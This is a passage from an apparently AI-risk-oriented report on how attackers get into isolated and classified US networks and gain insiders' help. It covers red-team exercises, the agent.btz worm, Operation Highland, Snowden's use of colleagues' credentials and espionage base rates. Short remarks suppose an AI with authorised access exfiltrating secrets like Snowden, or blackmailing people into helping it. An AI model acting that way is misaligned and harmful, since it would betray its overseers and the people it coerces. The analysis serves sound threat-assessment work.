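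Both attacks made the news because they succeeded. Penland said that the laboratory's defences usually stop such attacks, and reporters would not have covered a mailing that the filters caught. The 11 percent therefore probably overstates how often the laboratory's staff respond to a typical phishing email. It may be closer to the response rate for a well-resourced attacker. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Oak Ridge National Laboratory* lists the 2011 attack as espionage, with China as the suspected sponsor. An executive at a security company told SC Magazine that attackers of this kind were getting more than 10 percent of recipients to click.

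### Red teams at military commands

The Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is the best public source on how far an attacker could get inside a military network, which click rates don't show. Every year it sends red teams against the combatant commands, usually during an exercise. These commands are the headquarters that direct US forces in a region or for a function such as transport. The red teams can use software flaws, stolen passwords and physical break-ins as well as deception.

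DOT&E's *Cybersecurity* covers fiscal 2018 and more than 50 assessments of commands and armed services. It describes a growing number of cases in which red teams had more trouble gaining or keeping access. One Army team ran more than 200 events that year and portrayed the enemy as planned in most of them, but it increasingly needed more time. DOT&E attributed this partly to better defences and partly to the testers having too little time to prepare. It called the improvement encouraging but judged that potential adversaries were improving at least as fast.

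According to the same report, which draws on four years of exercises, red teams preferred stolen credentials to software flaws because using a valid login carries less risk of detection. In Verizon's company data, software flaws are the most common way in. But the red teams also lacked the time and money to develop new tools, and a team without new software exploits will naturally turn to passwords. The difference therefore doesn't show that people matter more at military commands than at companies. A stolen credential also doesn't always mean that somebody was deceived, since attackers can find passwords in files or take them from a computer they have already compromised.

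DOT&E reported worse findings a year later in *FY19 Cybersecurity*, based on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services. Red teams used stolen credentials to move across networks, raise their privileges and steal critical military information "at will". They showed again that a person who gets into a building can give remote attackers a way into its computers. DOT&E saw very few cases in which defenders quickly detected an intrusion and responded effectively. It advised the Pentagon to assume that intruders could get into every system and network.

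Slow detection removes much of the advantage a hardened organisation is supposed to have. Links between organisations add to the problem. In one 2018 assessment, a second red team was able to attack another command because of the access the first team had gained at its own target.

Later reports suggest that the outer defences have improved. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* for fiscal 2022 records at least two commands where red teams could not get in, or could not move around even when the testers gave them access to the network. The second result is impressive because social engineering usually provides that access. Elsewhere, red teams still routinely breached the perimeter. The next edition, on fiscal 2023, describes the perimeter as effective at most of the commands and services assessed. Defenders also stopped more red teams before they reached their objectives, although teams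 that got inside generally succeeded.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives the most recent findings, from more than 70 events that included some activity at every combatant command. Red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access. Navy ships with an embedded cyber defence team and planned responses reported more of the incidents red teams caused. Assessors still often found gaps in how commands reported and responded to incidents.

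This apparent progress may partly reflect a loss of skill among the attackers. DOT&E reported in 2018 that skilled testers were leaving for better-paid commercial jobs, and by 2023 the red teams had lost many of their most experienced people. In its 2025 report, DOT&E presented its finding about access alongside a request for more resources for the red teams, so it doesn't seem to attribute the change to better defence alone.

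### How exercises differ from real attacks

Exercises are in some ways easier for the attacker than real operations. Members of a military red team don't risk arrest or a diplomatic crisis, and if defenders catch them, they can try again at the next event. They sometimes start with access that the organisers granted or another red team obtained months earlier, whereas a foreign spy has to gain it. Results from teams that started with access are evidence about what happens after entry, but are of little use for estimating how often entry succeeds.

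In other ways an exercise is harder for the attacker than a real operation, or at least uses a weaker attacker. DOT&E wrote in 2019 that most of its red teams operated at a moderate level of threat or below, and that none could "routinely operate at the advanced nation-state level". Some teams had declined so far that the office could no longer use them effectively. Exercises and tests usually last a week or two, whereas a state can wait for years. The intelligence agencies also classify what they know about foreign methods so highly that testers can't fully imitate those methods. DOT&E's 2022 report still called the gap between testers and real attackers large. The office has tried to narrow it with longer operations, including one in 2023 that lasted about six months and involved three red teams.

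These two biases don't simply cancel out. A red team's successes are more informative than its failures, at least about entry. If a moderately skilled team gets in from outside using a stolen password, a capable state could very probably do the same, even though the testers had nothing to fear. If the team fails, the state might still succeed. But a success is weaker evidence about an attacker who must avoid being caught, because a red team that breaks in on its third attempt has shown only that a patient attacker can do so when failed attempts go unpunished.

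Exercises reveal much less about whether attackers could take control. In 2019 DOT&E noted that most exercises and tests did not allow red teams to cause major disruption, so they could not show whether a command would have kept working. Commanders want their staff to complete their training, and a red team that shut down the headquarters early on would prevent that. The 2019 teams took control of nothing, but they came closest when they passed stolen information to the side playing the enemy, which used it to demonstrate how badly theft could harm real missions. By fiscal 2025 the commands were allowing "controlled, low-impact effects".

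### Classified networks

DOT&E's public reports give no success rates, only words such as "most", "routinely" and "very few". It keeps the details in classified reports, one for each command or service it assesses. When a red team moved freely through a command's networks, readers usually can't tell whether it was on an office system connected to the internet or on one that carried secrets.

The 2025 report gives few details about the classified networks it names. DOT&E completed a study of an Air Force research complex that covered both the service's ordinary network and its Secret-level one, and found weaknesses that exposed data. It doesn't say which network they were on. DOT&E also planned to test the part of SIPRNet, the military's main Secret-level network, that Army units use in the field. Its most specific criticism is that the channels for reporting incidents on highly classified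 or sensitive networks had deficiencies. The office also assesses nuclear command systems but keeps those results classified.

Figures on deception are scarcer still. DOT&E lists a dedicated phishing campaign at US Africa Command in fiscal 2018 but publishes no click rate for it. In fiscal 2025, the Army began a broader assessment of its own testing organisation that includes a phishing test of staff and checks on physical security and networks. The work continues into fiscal 2026. If the Army releases the results, they could provide a much better comparison with company staff than the West Point cadets do. For now, people outside government must rely mainly on the few publicly known incidents to learn how intruders get onto classified networks.

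## The 2008 infection of US classified military networks

The best-known of these incidents is the 2008 infection of US military networks by agent.btz. Agent.btz is a worm, a malicious program that copies itself between computers, and it spreads mainly on removable drives such as USB sticks. William Lynn, who was deputy defence secretary when the Pentagon disclosed the details in August 2010, gives the main official account in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He calls the infection the most significant breach of US military computers up to that time.

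### From a laptop to the Secret network

Someone at a base in the Middle East put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop. According to Lynn, the code on the drive uploaded itself to a network belonging to Central Command, the headquarters for US forces in the region, and spread undetected through unclassified and classified systems.

According to the intelligence agencies' wiki page on air gaps, which The Intercept published, Agent.btz reached the Secret-level SIPRNet in July 2008, when an authorised user plugged a thumb drive into an infected unclassified computer and then into SIPRNet. Lynn gave much the same explanation in a talk transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, saying that a thumb drive had been transferring data from unclassified networks to classified ones.

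The military seems to have taken some months to notice. The Washington Times (2010) reported that General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, dated the compromise to late 2008, and that news of the infection came out that November. The Pentagon banned removable drives that same month.

The military took nearly 14 months to clean out the worm, in an effort it called Operation Buckshot Yankee. Shachtman (2010), in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack*, attributes the delay less to the worm than to the state of the networks. General Kevin Chilton, the head of US Strategic Command, asked how many computers the military had and still had no answer more than a month later. The ban on drives lasted until February 2010, when the Pentagon again allowed limited use of them (Associated Press, 2010).

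The infection also contributed to the founding of US Cyber Command, which combined the military's cyber defence units. Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the merger in June 2009, and the command began work in May 2010. Lynn describes Buckshot Yankee as a turning point in US strategy, but Shachtman notes that senior officers were already considering a merger before November 2008. The command's creation is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the worm did.

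### The dispute over who was behind it

Lynn writes that a foreign intelligence agency placed the code on the flash drive, but he doesn't name the agency. Some people who worked on the clean-up told Shachtman they were reluctant to blame a hostile government. One officer said that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that months of forensic work never made clear who was responsible.

Shachtman also wonders why a spy service would launch such a weak attack. Agent.btz was a variant of an older worm that the security company Symantec had rated a "very low" risk in 2007. Administrators could stop it spreading by banning removable drives or turning off the Windows feature that automatically started programs on them. SecurityWeek reported that some outside specialists also found it hard to believe the incident had happened as Lynn described. Lynn agreed with Shachtman that the worm was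 not "the most capable threat", but thought the compromise was more worrying because a weak tool had been enough.

The worm's crudeness is weak evidence that a spy service didn't make it, because a spy service has no reason to use a sophisticated tool where a simple one will do. The wiki page also supports Lynn on this point. Its contributors attributed agent.btz to a hacking group sponsored by the FSB, Russia's Federal Security Service, and cited an NSA threat assessment from early 2010. They were writing for colleagues with clearances and had no reason to try to impress the public, so their view of who made the worm probably deserves more weight than the doubts of a few unnamed officers.

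But a Russian agency could have made the worm without aiming it at that laptop. Securelist's *Agent.btz*, an analysis by the security company Kaspersky, traces the worm's first versions to 2007. In 2011 Kaspersky's products detected it on the computers of about 63,000 users in 147 countries, with Russia at the top of the list. Those figures come from three years after the infection and partly reflect where Kaspersky has customers. Still, a worm that spreads this widely could have reached a base in the Middle East without anyone sending it there.

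According to the same wiki, the NSA's threat centre had no evidence of any successful targeted attack through removable drives. That is hard to reconcile with Lynn's account, although people edit wikis piecemeal and the sentence may be older than the passage on agent.btz. The most likely explanation is that Russian intelligence released a tool that spread widely, and that it reached SIPRNet because somebody was careless. A deliberate operation against Central Command remains possible.

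In a popular but unconfirmed version of the story, the spies left the infected drive in the car park of a US base, where somebody found it and plugged it in. If this were true, the case would begin with social engineering, since a planted drive exploits people's curiosity. Neither Lynn's article nor the wiki page mentions a car park. Kaspersky's analyst, who quotes the story from Wikipedia, did not know whether it was accurate and had heard several other versions.

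### How ordinary work crosses an air gap

People who work on a classified network often need information from outside it. The approved route is through a guard, a system that connects networks of different classification and filters what passes between them. Most guards admit only strictly formatted messages and scan them for viruses. A thumb drive is quicker and can carry any kind of file. The public accounts don't record why the user in 2008 moved the drive, but moving a file for work would be an ordinary reason.

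According to the wiki page, staff regularly bypassed the guards, though its contributors could not tell how many did so deliberately rather than through negligence. People also "often" connected SIPRNet computers to the internet by accident. After the infection, the military ordered staff not to carry data between networks on removable drives, but the contributors observed that such orders "are easily ignored". They also wrote that most people would not call SIPRNet an air-gapped network. The case therefore tests isolation as the military practised it, which was looser than a true air gap.

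The wiki page lists earlier virus infections on classified military networks in August 2003, March 2004 and August 2004, apparently through unauthorised internet connections. Yet Lynn said in his talk that until 2008 officials had not thought anyone could penetrate the classified networks. The earlier viruses were not aimed at classified systems, which may be why they did not change officials' minds.

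Vetting and reporting suspicious approaches could not have helped, since there is no sign that the user was disloyal or that anyone had approached them. Whoever made the worm did not need to know the user existed. In Verizon's terms, the incident would count towards the "human element" in breaches, but not as phishing or pretexting.

Nobody had to be persuaded in this case, so a more persuasive attacker would have gained nothing. Persuasion could still help an attacker get across an air gap, because someone who breaks a rule for convenience would probably also break it for a colleague who asked politely, or for an attacker who sounded like one. The wiki page describes a 2004 exercise in which US Air Force staff played the intruders. They used fabricated credentials to enter the other side's headquarters and installed a device that joined two separate networks, so that they could get in later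 from the internet.

Technical attacks on the guards had less recorded success. One group of hackers stole a file of what the wiki's contributors believed were passwords for guards between the military's unclassified network and SIPRNet, but there were no reports that the hackers had managed to use them. The NSA's threat centre had no reports of anyone breaking into a network through a guard, but extensive reports of staff going around them. The centre could count only the break-ins that somebody detected, and staff who break rules are easier to catch than skilled hackers. Even so, staff shortcuts seem to have been a greater weakness than the guards themselves.

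### What the worm could do from the isolated side

Agent.btz could be a serious problem on a computer with an internet connection. It tries to download another program from a fixed internet address, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Agent.btz* (2017). Some configurations can also search a computer for data and open a backdoor to a remote server, through which the worm's operators could in principle send it new instructions.

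Computers on SIPRNet had no connection to the public internet, or only what Shachtman calls the "thinnest" of links. Without a usable connection, an operator could not use the backdoor and might never learn that the worm had reached a classified network.

The worm did have a slow way to get data out. When it could not reach its server, it saved information about the infected computer and a log of its own activity on any USB drive plugged into it. If someone later plugged the drive into an infected computer with internet access, the worm tried to send this information to its operators. The wiki page describes the information as the layout of the network. A network layout would help an intruder plan a further attack, but it is much less valuable than the operational plans that Lynn feared losing.

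It is unclear whether any data left the networks. Lynn wrote that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers and that the program was "poised to deliver" plans to an adversary, which describes a danger rather than a known loss. An officer who took part in the clean-up told Shachtman that nobody knew exactly how much information the worm had grabbed, whether it got out or who received it. If staff were carrying drives in both directions for months, some details of the network may well have reached the worm's operators.

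The evidence on whether anyone took control of the computers is a little firmer. The wiki's contributors wrote that the incident caused many infections on classified and unclassified networks, but that there was "no evidence" that anyone had gained control of a classified Defense Department computer. The department could not count its own computers, so it may have missed something. But the contributors were writing in a secret document and had little reason to play down the damage.

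The page also describes a later variant, which the NSA was tracking in August 2009. According to the page, this variant was the only known malware of its kind that could pass communications between the internet and an air-gapped network, and it could do so only if people kept using the same infected drives on both sides. This suggests that the 2008 version could not relay commands.

Even with such a bridge, commands would move only as fast as someone carried the drive. If an employee took it across and back once a day, an intruder who needed twenty exchanges to find and enter a particular server would wait twenty days, and would fail if the employee went on leave or bought a new drive. An attacker can avoid the wait by building all the instructions into the malware beforehand, as the makers of the Stuxnet worm did at Iran's enrichment plant, but must then know the target in great detail.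 Nothing on the public record suggests that agent.btz carried such instructions.

Lynn wrote in 2010 that more than 100 foreign intelligence organisations were trying to break into US networks. With so many attackers, it is odd that a crude worm caused the most significant breach to date. Perhaps isolation and the other defences were stopping nearly all the more capable attackers, or perhaps those attackers were on the networks undetected.

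### Operation Highland

A case from 2026 shows that an intruder can stay hidden on an isolated network for years. In June, the security company Sygnia published its investigation of an intrusion it calls Operation Highland and attributes to Velvet Ant, a hacking group with links to China. *Sygnia uncovers Velvet Ant breach dating back to 2016* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the victim was a major organisation and that part of its network had no direct connection to the internet. Sygnia found traces of the intruders there from as early as 2016. *AI Autopsy* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the victim as an unnamed provider of critical infrastructure.

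The group first established itself on internet-facing servers and moved from there through the organisation's ordinary IT network. It then used a web server to pass commands to machines in the isolated part. Once inside, the group replaced the software that checks users' logins with altered copies. Some copies accepted a secret password, and others recorded legitimate users' usernames and passwords as they logged in. According to The Hacker News (2026), resetting passwords did little good because the intruders controlled the program that checked the new ones.

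The network wasn't physically separate from less protected networks, although Muncaster calls it air-gapped. A compromised web server could open sessions on machines inside it, so nobody had to carry a drive across. Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps told Muncaster that defenders should ask whether any path to a system exists, rather than whether it is directly connected to the internet.

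None of these three accounts mentions a phishing email, a false pretext or a recruited insider. They also don't explain how the group got onto the first servers, so somebody may have fallen for a trick at that stage. After that, the group didn't rely on deceiving people or on a remarkable software flaw. Chen Tiktin, who led Sygnia's response team, said there was no new exploit to catch and that the intruders' activity was "indistinguishable from legitimate administrative activity". Employees helped the intruders only by logging in as usual, so the malware depended on ordinary work, as in 2008.

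Isolation made the clean-up harder. Most of the affected machines could not download clean software, and a faulty replacement for the login programs could have locked administrators out, so Sygnia built a laboratory to rehearse the repairs.

Rob Hughes, head of information security at RSA, told Muncaster that the group's scouting and concealment had taken a great deal of human effort over ten years, and that AI could reduce the time and skill required. If Hughes is right, AI may threaten isolated networks more by doing this technical work than by manipulating the people who run them.

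The Highland intruders also came much closer to control than anyone is known to have done through agent.btz. They could run scripts at will on machines in the isolated network and used this access to take sensitive data, though none of the accounts reports that they disrupted the victim's services or operated its equipment. In 2008 the worm crossed the separation between networks, but as far as is publicly known, its makers never had a working connection to the computers it reached.

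## Edward Snowden's access at the National Security Agency

Edward Snowden was a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii who copied a huge number of secret documents and, in 2013, gave many of them to journalists. He worked on the classified side of the air gap, so he did not have to cross it. People usually cite him as an insider who abused his access, but officials also say he got colleagues to lend him their login details. His case may therefore show how easily vetted staff can be deceived by someone they already trust.

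The most detailed official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which congressional staff spent two years preparing. The public version is heavily redacted.

### What an administrator could do

Snowden moved to Hawaii in spring 2012 as a systems administrator for Dell. His duties included moving large numbers of files between servers, so when he began copying documents in bulk that July, the traffic looked normal and set off no alerts. He used two downloading programs that the agency kept on its classified networks for administrators. He also wrote a short script to collect numbered internal web pages in order, and used his privileges to search other employees' personal network drives. According to the House Intelligence Committee, none of this took advanced computer skills.

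Snowden had some control over the networks as well as access to their contents. In June 2012 he installed a software patch meant to fix a weakness in a group of classified servers. The patch crashed the servers, and several NSA sites lost network access. Although this was an accident, one contractor had briefly disrupted a classified network more than the makers of agent.btz are known to have done.

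The NSA later told Congress that it had denied Snowden access to some information on its internal network. A news report quoted in emptywheel's *As with Manning Leak, Snowden Leak Reveals DOD Doesn’t Protect Security* (2013) therefore seems too broad in claiming that an administrator like him could look at any file he wanted, with little auditing. In March 2013 he took a job as an analyst with another contractor, Booz Allen Hamilton, which let him see more documents. His new desk did not have the kind of computer he had been using to get files out, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old building after hours, though his new job gave him no reason to be there.

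Vetting had given the NSA some chances to look at him more closely. In 2010 the CIA, his former employer, refused him access to its information because of an entry in the shared clearance database. Investigators missed this history in the government's periodic recheck of his background, which ended in May 2011. They did not try to speak to his CIA supervisors and obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. Continuous vetting has since replaced such rechecks and should make this particular failure less likely if agencies share what they know.

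### The dispute over colleagues' passwords

Reuters started the dispute in November 2013 with a story that relied on unnamed sources. BusinessTech also ran it, as *Snowden had help accessing NSA material* (2013). One source, described as close to several government investigations, said the NSA had removed "a handful" of employees from their assignments for giving Snowden their login details. A second said he "may have persuaded" between 20 and 25 colleagues in Hawaii to give him theirs by saying he needed them for his work as an administrator.

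The higher number became famous, but it has the weaker basis. Readers can't tell how the second source knew it, and "may have" suggests an estimate. Reuters also wrote that Snowden had worked at the Hawaii site for about a month, although he had been at the NSA in Hawaii for over a year. Reuters may have counted only his last job.

Snowden denied the story in an online question session on 23 January 2014. "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers," he wrote, according to DW's *Snowden live chat*. Reuters had not directly accused him of stealing any, as ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) points out. Snowden knows better than anyone what he did, but he was facing criminal charges and had good reason to deny it. His wording also doesn't rule out that he tricked one or two people.

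Less than three weeks later, the NSA gave Congress a much more specific account in *Congressional Notification- Resignation of NSA Employee* (Bauman, 2014). On 18 June 2013, a civilian employee admitted to the FBI that he had let Snowden use his digital certificate, a form of electronic identification, to reach classified information on the internal network. At Snowden's request, he also typed his password at Snowden's computer. Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge, which gave him even more access. The employee did not know that Snowden planned to leak anything. He lost his clearance and resigned.

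The employee's admission is the best evidence that Snowden deceived a colleague. He made it months before the Reuters story, and it ended his career. Bauman, the agency's head of legislative affairs, reported the admission second-hand, and the NSA had an interest in showing Congress that it had held someone responsible. But an agency protecting its reputation would be unlikely to invent an employee who had broken its rules. After the memo came out, Snowden's legal adviser Jesselyn Radack told NBC News (*Snowden Swiped Password From NSA Coworker*) that he stood by his denial, and accused the NSA of a history of scapegoating innocent employees and misleading Congress.

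The memo leaves open whether more than one person helped him. Its purpose was to report on discipline, and it also implicates two more "affiliates", a member of the armed forces and a contractor. Both lost their access in August 2013, but Bauman does not explain what they had done. These three people could be the "handful" in the Reuters story.

The House Intelligence Committee wrote in 2016 that Snowden had asked "several" co-workers for their credentials. The footnote cites a briefing that the NSA gave committee staff on 22 July 2013, before either the Reuters story or the memo, so the statement is not independent confirmation from a later and longer inquiry. The committee did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, to avoid interfering with a possible trial. Its staff instead spoke to officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues.

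The review's reliability on other matters is also in doubt. Barton Gellman, one of the journalists who received Snowden's documents, attacked its published summary in an article for The Century Foundation. The committee wrote that Snowden had never obtained a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman said he had seen the state's record of it, with the diploma's number and date. He also disputed the statement that Snowden took 1.5 million documents, because intelligence chiefs had repeatedly said they could only surmise the total. Gellman acknowledges that he is not a neutral critic, but both points can be checked. He did not address the claim about credentials.

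Investigators may never have been able to count the people who helped Snowden. Officials told The New York Times in December 2013 that he had covered his tracks by logging in with other employees' passwords, and that they still did not know everything he took (Common Dreams, 2013). If so, the network would have logged some of his activity under other employees' names. Investigators would then have depended partly on colleagues' admissions, and colleagues who had seen others lose their jobs had a strong reason to keep quiet.

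Snowden explained his access differently in his 2019 memoir, which Venafi's *Exceeding Authorized Access* summarises. He writes that his managers had approved a system he built to collect documents from other NSA sites, the CIA and the FBI and show each employee the ones they were cleared to see. On this account, he didn't need anyone else's login. This could be true of most of what he took, and the NSA's memo could still be correct, if he used a colleague's certificate for the rest.

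The evidence best suggests that one colleague certainly helped Snowden, two or three more probably did, and 20 to 25 may have, though the only source for that last figure is unnamed. None of the accounts gives the number of people who refused, so the case can't provide a success rate to compare with the phishing trials.

Snowden and the committee disagree about nearly everything else, but they agree that most of his access came from his job. Even if every colleague had refused to share a password, he would still have left with an enormous number of documents.

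### Why colleagues believed him

The employee in the NSA's memo was only partly deceived. He knew that the agency had denied Snowden the access, but he let him have it anyway. He was wrong about why Snowden wanted it, and he didn't realise that Snowden was recording his password. Like the person who carried a thumb drive onto SIPRNet in 2008, he broke a rule that he presumably thought did not matter much on this occasion, and training people to spot suspicious strangers would not have helped.

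Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy, told Reuters that in the classified world, someone with a clearance is "presumed to be trustworthy". This is reasonable, since the government has investigated these people and they could hardly work together if they constantly doubted each other. But vetting can therefore make deception easier once somebody is inside. Aaron Ferguson was similarly helped by West Point cadets' habit of obeying colonels.

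Two smaller deceptions show that trust better than the passwords do, because neither required a colleague to break a rule. In 2012 another administrator noticed that Snowden's personal network drive was using far more space than most people's and asked him what he was doing. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden described a task that fit his job. The copying continued into 2013. In May of that year, he told his supervisor at Booz Allen that he needed two weeks' unpaid leave for medical treatment, and flew to Hong Kong. Even Gellman accepts that this reason was false. The company began looking for him only on 3 June, after the leave had ended, and reported him to NSA security on 5 June, the day the first article appeared.

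An outsider would find these tricks much harder to use. Snowden's excuse about the drive was believable because his job involved moving files. The employee with the certificate typed his password at a computer on Snowden's desk. Someone who got the same password over the phone would have had no access to a computer where it worked.

### Controls on administrators

After the leaks, the NSA drew up 40 security measures under the name "Secure the Net". Congress also directed the agency to apply a two-person rule to its highest tier of systems administrators and some of the tier below. The House Intelligence Committee thought three fairly simple changes would have stopped Snowden or greatly reduced what he took: automatically detecting the misuse of downloading programs, disabling removable media on the computers of staff who did not need it, and requiring two people to approve any transfer of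 data onto such media.

A two-person rule would have made a difference mainly by requiring someone to look at what Snowden was copying and approve it each time. The administrator who asked about his drive had no duty to check his answer. The rule would probably have failed if the second person had been a friend who approved whatever Snowden showed him, which is roughly how the employee with the certificate behaved.

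The NSA was slow to put the measures into practice. It told Congress in June 2015 that it had completed 34 of the 40. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) tested seven of them, all concerned with privileged users, meaning people such as administrators who have more than ordinary access. The auditors visited four sites and reached these conclusions:

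| Measure | Finding in 2016 |
|---|---|
| New system of tiers for administrators | Effective |
| Count of administrators | Effective |
| Two-person access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly in place |
| Two-stage login for administrators | Partly in place |
| Technology to monitor privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer privileged users | Not effective |
| Fewer people authorised to move data on removable media | Not effective |

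The two-person control in the table governs entry to server rooms. The auditors found unlocked racks inside those rooms at three of the four sites. But even perfect control of the rooms would have done little to stop Snowden, who copied files from a desk. The last row is closer to his method, and the number of authorised people in that row rose in the year after the NSA established its first reliable count.

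Before the leaks, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It had tracked them on a spreadsheet that staff could no longer produce for the auditors. Its list of people authorised to move data had become corrupted in the months before Snowden left. To get a new count, the agency withdrew everyone's authority to move data and made them reapply, then treated the number of applications as a reduction from its earlier guess. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General concluded that the agency had not fully reduced the ability of insiders to take data out.

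The NSA replied that it had acted fast in an emergency and that nobody could eliminate the risk from insiders. Both points are fair, and the auditors accepted the second. The findings are ten years old, and the public has seen only a heavily redacted version, which FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) covered when the government released it. They show that in the three years after the most damaging leak in its history, the NSA only partly fixed the problem despite having every incentive to do so, but they don't show how well it controls its administrators now.

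### Manning and Teixeira

Two other Americans leaked classified material on a large scale without needing anyone's password. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, passed hundreds of thousands of documents to WikiLeaks in 2010. Her job gave her access to the networks that held them. She copied files onto rewritable discs, which people still used despite the ban on USB drives that followed agent.btz.

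Jack Teixeira belonged to an Air National Guard intelligence wing in Massachusetts. Police arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, for sharing top-secret information on the chat service Discord, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine. He later pleaded guilty. The Air Force's inspector general found that people in his unit had known he was looking for intelligence and had not passed on warning signs as they should have, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was giving the information to others. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels, and removed the wing's commander (MPR News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak*, 2023).

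Teixeira's case is discouraging because it came ten years after Snowden's, when everyone in a classified unit had heard of insider threats. People must be willing to get a colleague into trouble to report their suspicious behaviour, which is harder than reporting a stranger who asks odd questions at a conference.

To steal secrets this way, an outsider would first have to gain an insider's help and then use it to get the secrets out. The cases of Snowden, Manning and Teixeira suggest that the second step was easy where they worked, at least for someone in the right job. They can't be used to estimate how often the first step would succeed, because no outsider had to persuade or trick them into starting. Dividing the three of them by the number of people with clearances would not give a rate either. Their leaks became known because the documents reached the public, whereas an insider working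 for a foreign service would try to keep the theft secret. An AI system with authorised access could, like Snowden, skip the first step.

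## Spies inside intelligence agencies

Spies for foreign governments are better evidence than Snowden on whether an outsider can win an insider's help, because outsiders recruited some of them. The fullest public count is in Katherine Herbig's *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, which lists 209 American citizens who spied or tried to. Herbig worked mainly from open sources, such as press reports and books, and included people who defected, died or made a plea bargain before a court could convict them of espionage. The list also includes some leakers, such as Manning, and people who broke export controls.

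### Volunteers and recruits

Herbig groups the 209 by when they began:

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 26 | 15 | 16 | 57 |
| Recruited by family or friends | 7 | 12 | 11 | 30 |
| Caught before passing anything on | 6 | 29 | 19 | 54 |
| Spied for five years or more | 25 | 19 | 12 | 56 |
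| Held a clearance at the start | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |

More than half of these people volunteered to spy. Foreign intelligence officers recruited 57 others, or 27 percent of the total. Friends or relatives recruited another 30, as in John Walker's Navy spy ring.

The line between volunteers and recruits is less clear than it looks in the table. Herbig counts Benjamin Bishop as a volunteer. He was a 59-year-old contractor at US Pacific Command when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011. They became lovers, she asked for help with her research, and he gave her classified information on subjects including nuclear war plans and early warning radar. His clearance required him to disclose foreign contacts, and he listed her under a masculine version of her name. The press called it a honey trap. Prosecutors never charged her, and the public doesn't know whether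 she worked for Chinese intelligence. If she did, Bishop was a victim of social engineering as well as a spy, much like the Strategic Command employee who later gave secrets to someone from a dating site.

Herbig judged that the most common main motives among the 209 spies were money (102), loyalty to another country or cause (52), and resentment, usually about work (27). Coercion was the main motive for only five, all of whom began spying before 1980. 80,000 Hours lists blackmail as a way an AI might get people to help it, but foreign services seem to have had little success with it, unless blackmailed spies are unusually good at avoiding detection.

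Money was the main motive for 63 percent of spies who began in the 1980s and 37 percent of those who began later, while divided loyalties rose from 18 to 35 percent. Herbig thinks the figures changed partly because more people with foreign ties now hold sensitive jobs, and partly because her recent cases include more kinds of offence.

Long careers in espionage have also become rarer among recorded cases. Of the spies who began before 1980, 37 percent lasted at least five years, compared with 18 percent of those who began after 1989. Herbig finds this heartening, but the recent figure is probably too low, because someone who began in 2008 and was still spying in 2015 had lasted more than five years but could not be on the list. The public learned only in 2013 that Marta Velazquez, a lawyer in several government departments, had begun working for Cuba in 1983.

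### The rate per person

Turning the count of spies into a base rate requires an estimate of how many people could have spied, measured in clearance-years (one person holding a clearance for one year). The matching count is the 138 spies who held a clearance when they began. About half of the spies without a clearance relied on an accomplice who had one, or on secrets they remembered from an earlier job.

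The official totals of cleared people are patchy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*, nobody had produced a comprehensive count before 2010, and a 2009 estimate of 2.4 million turned out to be nearly 50 percent too low. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gave a figure of 4.3 million for March 1985 in *The Government's Program for Protecting National Security Information* (1985), leaving out the CIA and the NSA. In *Information Security* (1989), it gave 3.2 million for the end of 1987 and called this a fall of about 13 percent since 1985. A fall from 4.3 million would have been about 26 percent, so GAO must have been using a different figure for 1985. The total later peaked at 5.1 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), and stood at 4.2 million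 in October 2019, according to the ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020). (ODNI is the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies.)

An average of 4 million seems reasonable, though it is close to a guess for the years before 1980. Over the 69 years from 1947 to 2015, that makes 276 million clearance-years:

138 spies ÷ 276 million clearance-years = 0.5 per million

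Investigators have therefore identified about two new spies a year among about four million cleared people, or 0.5 per million. The rate would be 0.7 per million if the average number of cleared people was 3 million, and 0.4 if it was 5 million. Clearance data have not become much more reliable since. In *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), GAO checked 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee clearances at seven agencies and found 63 percent of them inaccurate or incomplete.

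Undiscovered spies are a bigger source of uncertainty than the headcount. If investigators had found only one in ten, the true rate would be 5 per million. The definition of a spy also matters. The Cato Institute, a think tank, counted 1,485 spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, but it included foreigners and people who stole from private organisations. Most of the 1,485 are irrelevant to how often an American with a security clearance becomes a spy.

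The rate also varied over time. Fifty people with security clearances began spying in the 1980s, which is about 1.3 per million clearance-years if 4 million people held clearances. The rate for 1990 to 2015 is about 0.4, although that figure may rise as more cases come to light.

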